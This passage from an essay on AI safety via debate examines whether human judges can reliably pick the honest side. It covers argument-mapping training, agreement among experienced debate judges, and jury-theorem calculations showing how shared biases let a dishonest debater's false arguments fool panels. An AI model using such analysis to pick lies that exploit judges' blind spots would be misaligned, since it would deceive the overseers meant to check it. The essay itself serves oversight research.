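Debate may overcome one cause of failed transfer. The Hechinger Report describes the psychologist Daniel Willingham's view that students usually fail to apply even general principles in new situations. One of his examples is an experiment in which people read how rebels took a dictator's fortress by splitting up and converging on it from several directions. The participants then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm healthy tissue. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, but most people didn't think of it unless they were told the story would help.

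These people could use the idea but didn't notice that it applied. In a debate, the honest side can point out when an idea applies, for instance by telling the judge that a medical study has the same flaw as an opinion poll they discussed earlier. But the dishonest side can offer a false comparison, and the judge may need to know some medicine to tell which comparison is sound.

### Drawing the argument

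Irving and Askell suggest argument mapping as one way to train judges. Students draw a diagram with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections below it, joined by lines that show what supports what. Van Gelder, one of the method's main advocates, stresses in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (2015) that the gains from teaching critical thinking depend a lot on how it is taught.

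Students in one university seminar improved on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test by 0.71 standard deviations more than a comparison group, and they also wrote better essays. But each question on that test comes with a short passage containing everything needed to answer it. The seminar therefore taught a skill that should help with an information gap once the debaters have supplied the facts. The result doesn't show that an argument map would help a judge who can't tell whether the reasons on it are true.

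There is also some evidence that people can get better at arguing without learning more about the subject. A meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer (2014), as summarised by Clearing House Unterricht, covered 1,235 students who learned together using computer programs. The programs improved the students' skill at arguing by 0.39 standard deviations but had no effect on their knowledge of the subject. This fits Irving and Askell's idea that the two are separate. Sceptics would care more about whether the students had become better at recognising right answers.

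### How far experienced judges agree

If judging arguments is a well-defined skill, people with years of practice at judging competitive debates should agree with each other more than beginners do. Eric Barnes's *Comparing Experienced Judges and Lay Judges* tested this at an elite tournament in 2014. Sixteen highly regarded judges and 40 people who had never seen competitive debating ranked the four teams in each of 20 debates. They worked in panels of three, and each judge wrote down a ranking before discussing it.

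Eric Barnes counted how often judges on the same panel disagreed about which of two teams had done better. The averages imply that two experienced judges agreed about 67% of the time and two beginners about 64%. Random rankings would agree 50% of the time. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but 20 debates are too few to rule out a real difference. Experience didn't help the judges of the detective debates find the culprit either.

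Panels seemed more consistent than individuals. In each of five debates, two panels of beginners ranked the teams separately. Their final rankings differed on an average of 0.8 of the six possible pairs of teams, so they agreed on about 87% of pairs. Discussion and voting apparently removed much of the individual variation.

But agreement doesn't show that the judges were accurate. The beginners were told to decide who had been most persuasive, and the experienced judges were doing much the same. A guide from WSDC, the world championships for school debating, tells judges not to reject a claim because they know it is false. If one side says that Britain made a million electric cars last year and the other side doesn't object, a judge who knows the true figure is 39,000 has to accept the claim. Judging this way may teach people to follow arguments closely, but it gives them no practice at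 picking the true side.

Judges can also agree because they share a bias. With both groups of judges in Eric Barnes's data, the team that opened the case for the motion tended to do badly and the team that closed the case against it tended to do well. The same pattern held in seven years of results from this tournament and at the 2014 world championships. Another study, *The "dirty slate"*, found signs of political bias in the judging of parliamentary debates.

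### What a majority vote adds

The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to judges who vote independently and are all equally likely to be right. If that likelihood is above 50%, a majority is more accurate than a single judge, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If it is below 50%, the majority's accuracy falls towards zero as the panel grows.

Take seven judges who are each right 58% of the time, about as often as the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates. The majority is right if four, five, six or seven of them are right. The chance that exactly k are right is

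C(7, k) × 0.58ᵏ × 0.42⁷⁻ᵏ

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of seven. For four to seven judges this gives 29.3%, 24.3%, 11.2% and 2.2%, which add up to 67%. Seven judges who are each right 42% of the time have a correct majority only 33% of the time.

Real judges' mistakes are correlated, because they read the same debate and share many beliefs. Suppose the true answer is believable on half of the questions, and each judge is right 80% of the time on those. On the other half it is surprising, and each judge is right 36% of the time. Each judge is still right 58% of the time overall, but a majority does much worse than the theorem implies.

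| Number of judges | Independent, each right 58% | Independent, each right 42% | Shared bias, each right 58% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 42% | 58% |
| 3 | 62% | 38% | 60% |
| 7 | 67% | 33% | 59% |
| 25 | 79% | 21% | 54% |
| 101 | 95% | 5% | 50% |

With the shared bias, a panel of 101 is less accurate than one judge. The panel is nearly always right when the truth is believable but nearly always wrong when the truth is surprising. Carro and colleagues' panels had a similar problem when most members held the same false belief.

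The correlation between any two judges' mistakes in this example is only about 0.2. Statisticians can convert a correlation ρ into the number of independent judges whose combined vote would vary as much as that of n real ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ρ = 0.2, seven judges are worth about 3.2 independent ones, and no panel is worth more than five, however large it gets.

Shared bias also makes superjudges harder to find. Irving and Askell would ideally like to choose judges without relying on known answers, and one filter they mention is comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges. In this example, that filter would remove the people who are right about surprising truths, because they usually disagree with the majority.

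### Judges with different weaknesses

Replacing three of the seven biased judges with people who have the opposite bias, and so find believable whatever surprises the other four, raises the majority's accuracy from 59% to 69%, even though none of the new judges is more accurate than the people they replaced. Adding 94 more judges with the original bias would instead have reduced the majority's accuracy from 59% to 50%.

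Variety among judges also makes it harder for a dishonest debater to find a lie that works. If a debater has ten false arguments, each with a 20% chance of fooling any given judge, the chance that at least one fools a single judge is 89%, as calculated earlier. Seven judges with identical weaknesses are no safer. But if their weaknesses are unrelated, each argument has only a 3.3% chance of fooling a majority of the seven, and the chance that any of the ten does so falls to 29%. A debater with hundreds of such arguments would still probably find one that works.

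Judges whose weaknesses differ may be hard to find. People with opposing political views are easy to recruit, and their biases might cancel out on political questions, but long arguments or jargon may impress both sides equally. Mixing experienced judges with beginners wouldn't have removed the speaking-order bias in Eric Barnes's tournament, because both groups had it. Choosing only the best performers could also make a panel less varied. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers, from whom the superforecasters came, were 83% male, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training.

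Letting judges talk to each other makes their mistakes less independent, but it can still make them more accurate. In the forecasting tournament, people who could see the spread of others' forecasts were more accurate than those working alone, and teams that could discuss the questions were more accurate still. Mellers and colleagues attribute this partly to team members sharing news articles and explaining their reasons. Debate judges who have all read the same transcript have less to tell each other, unless some of them know things about the subject that the others don't.
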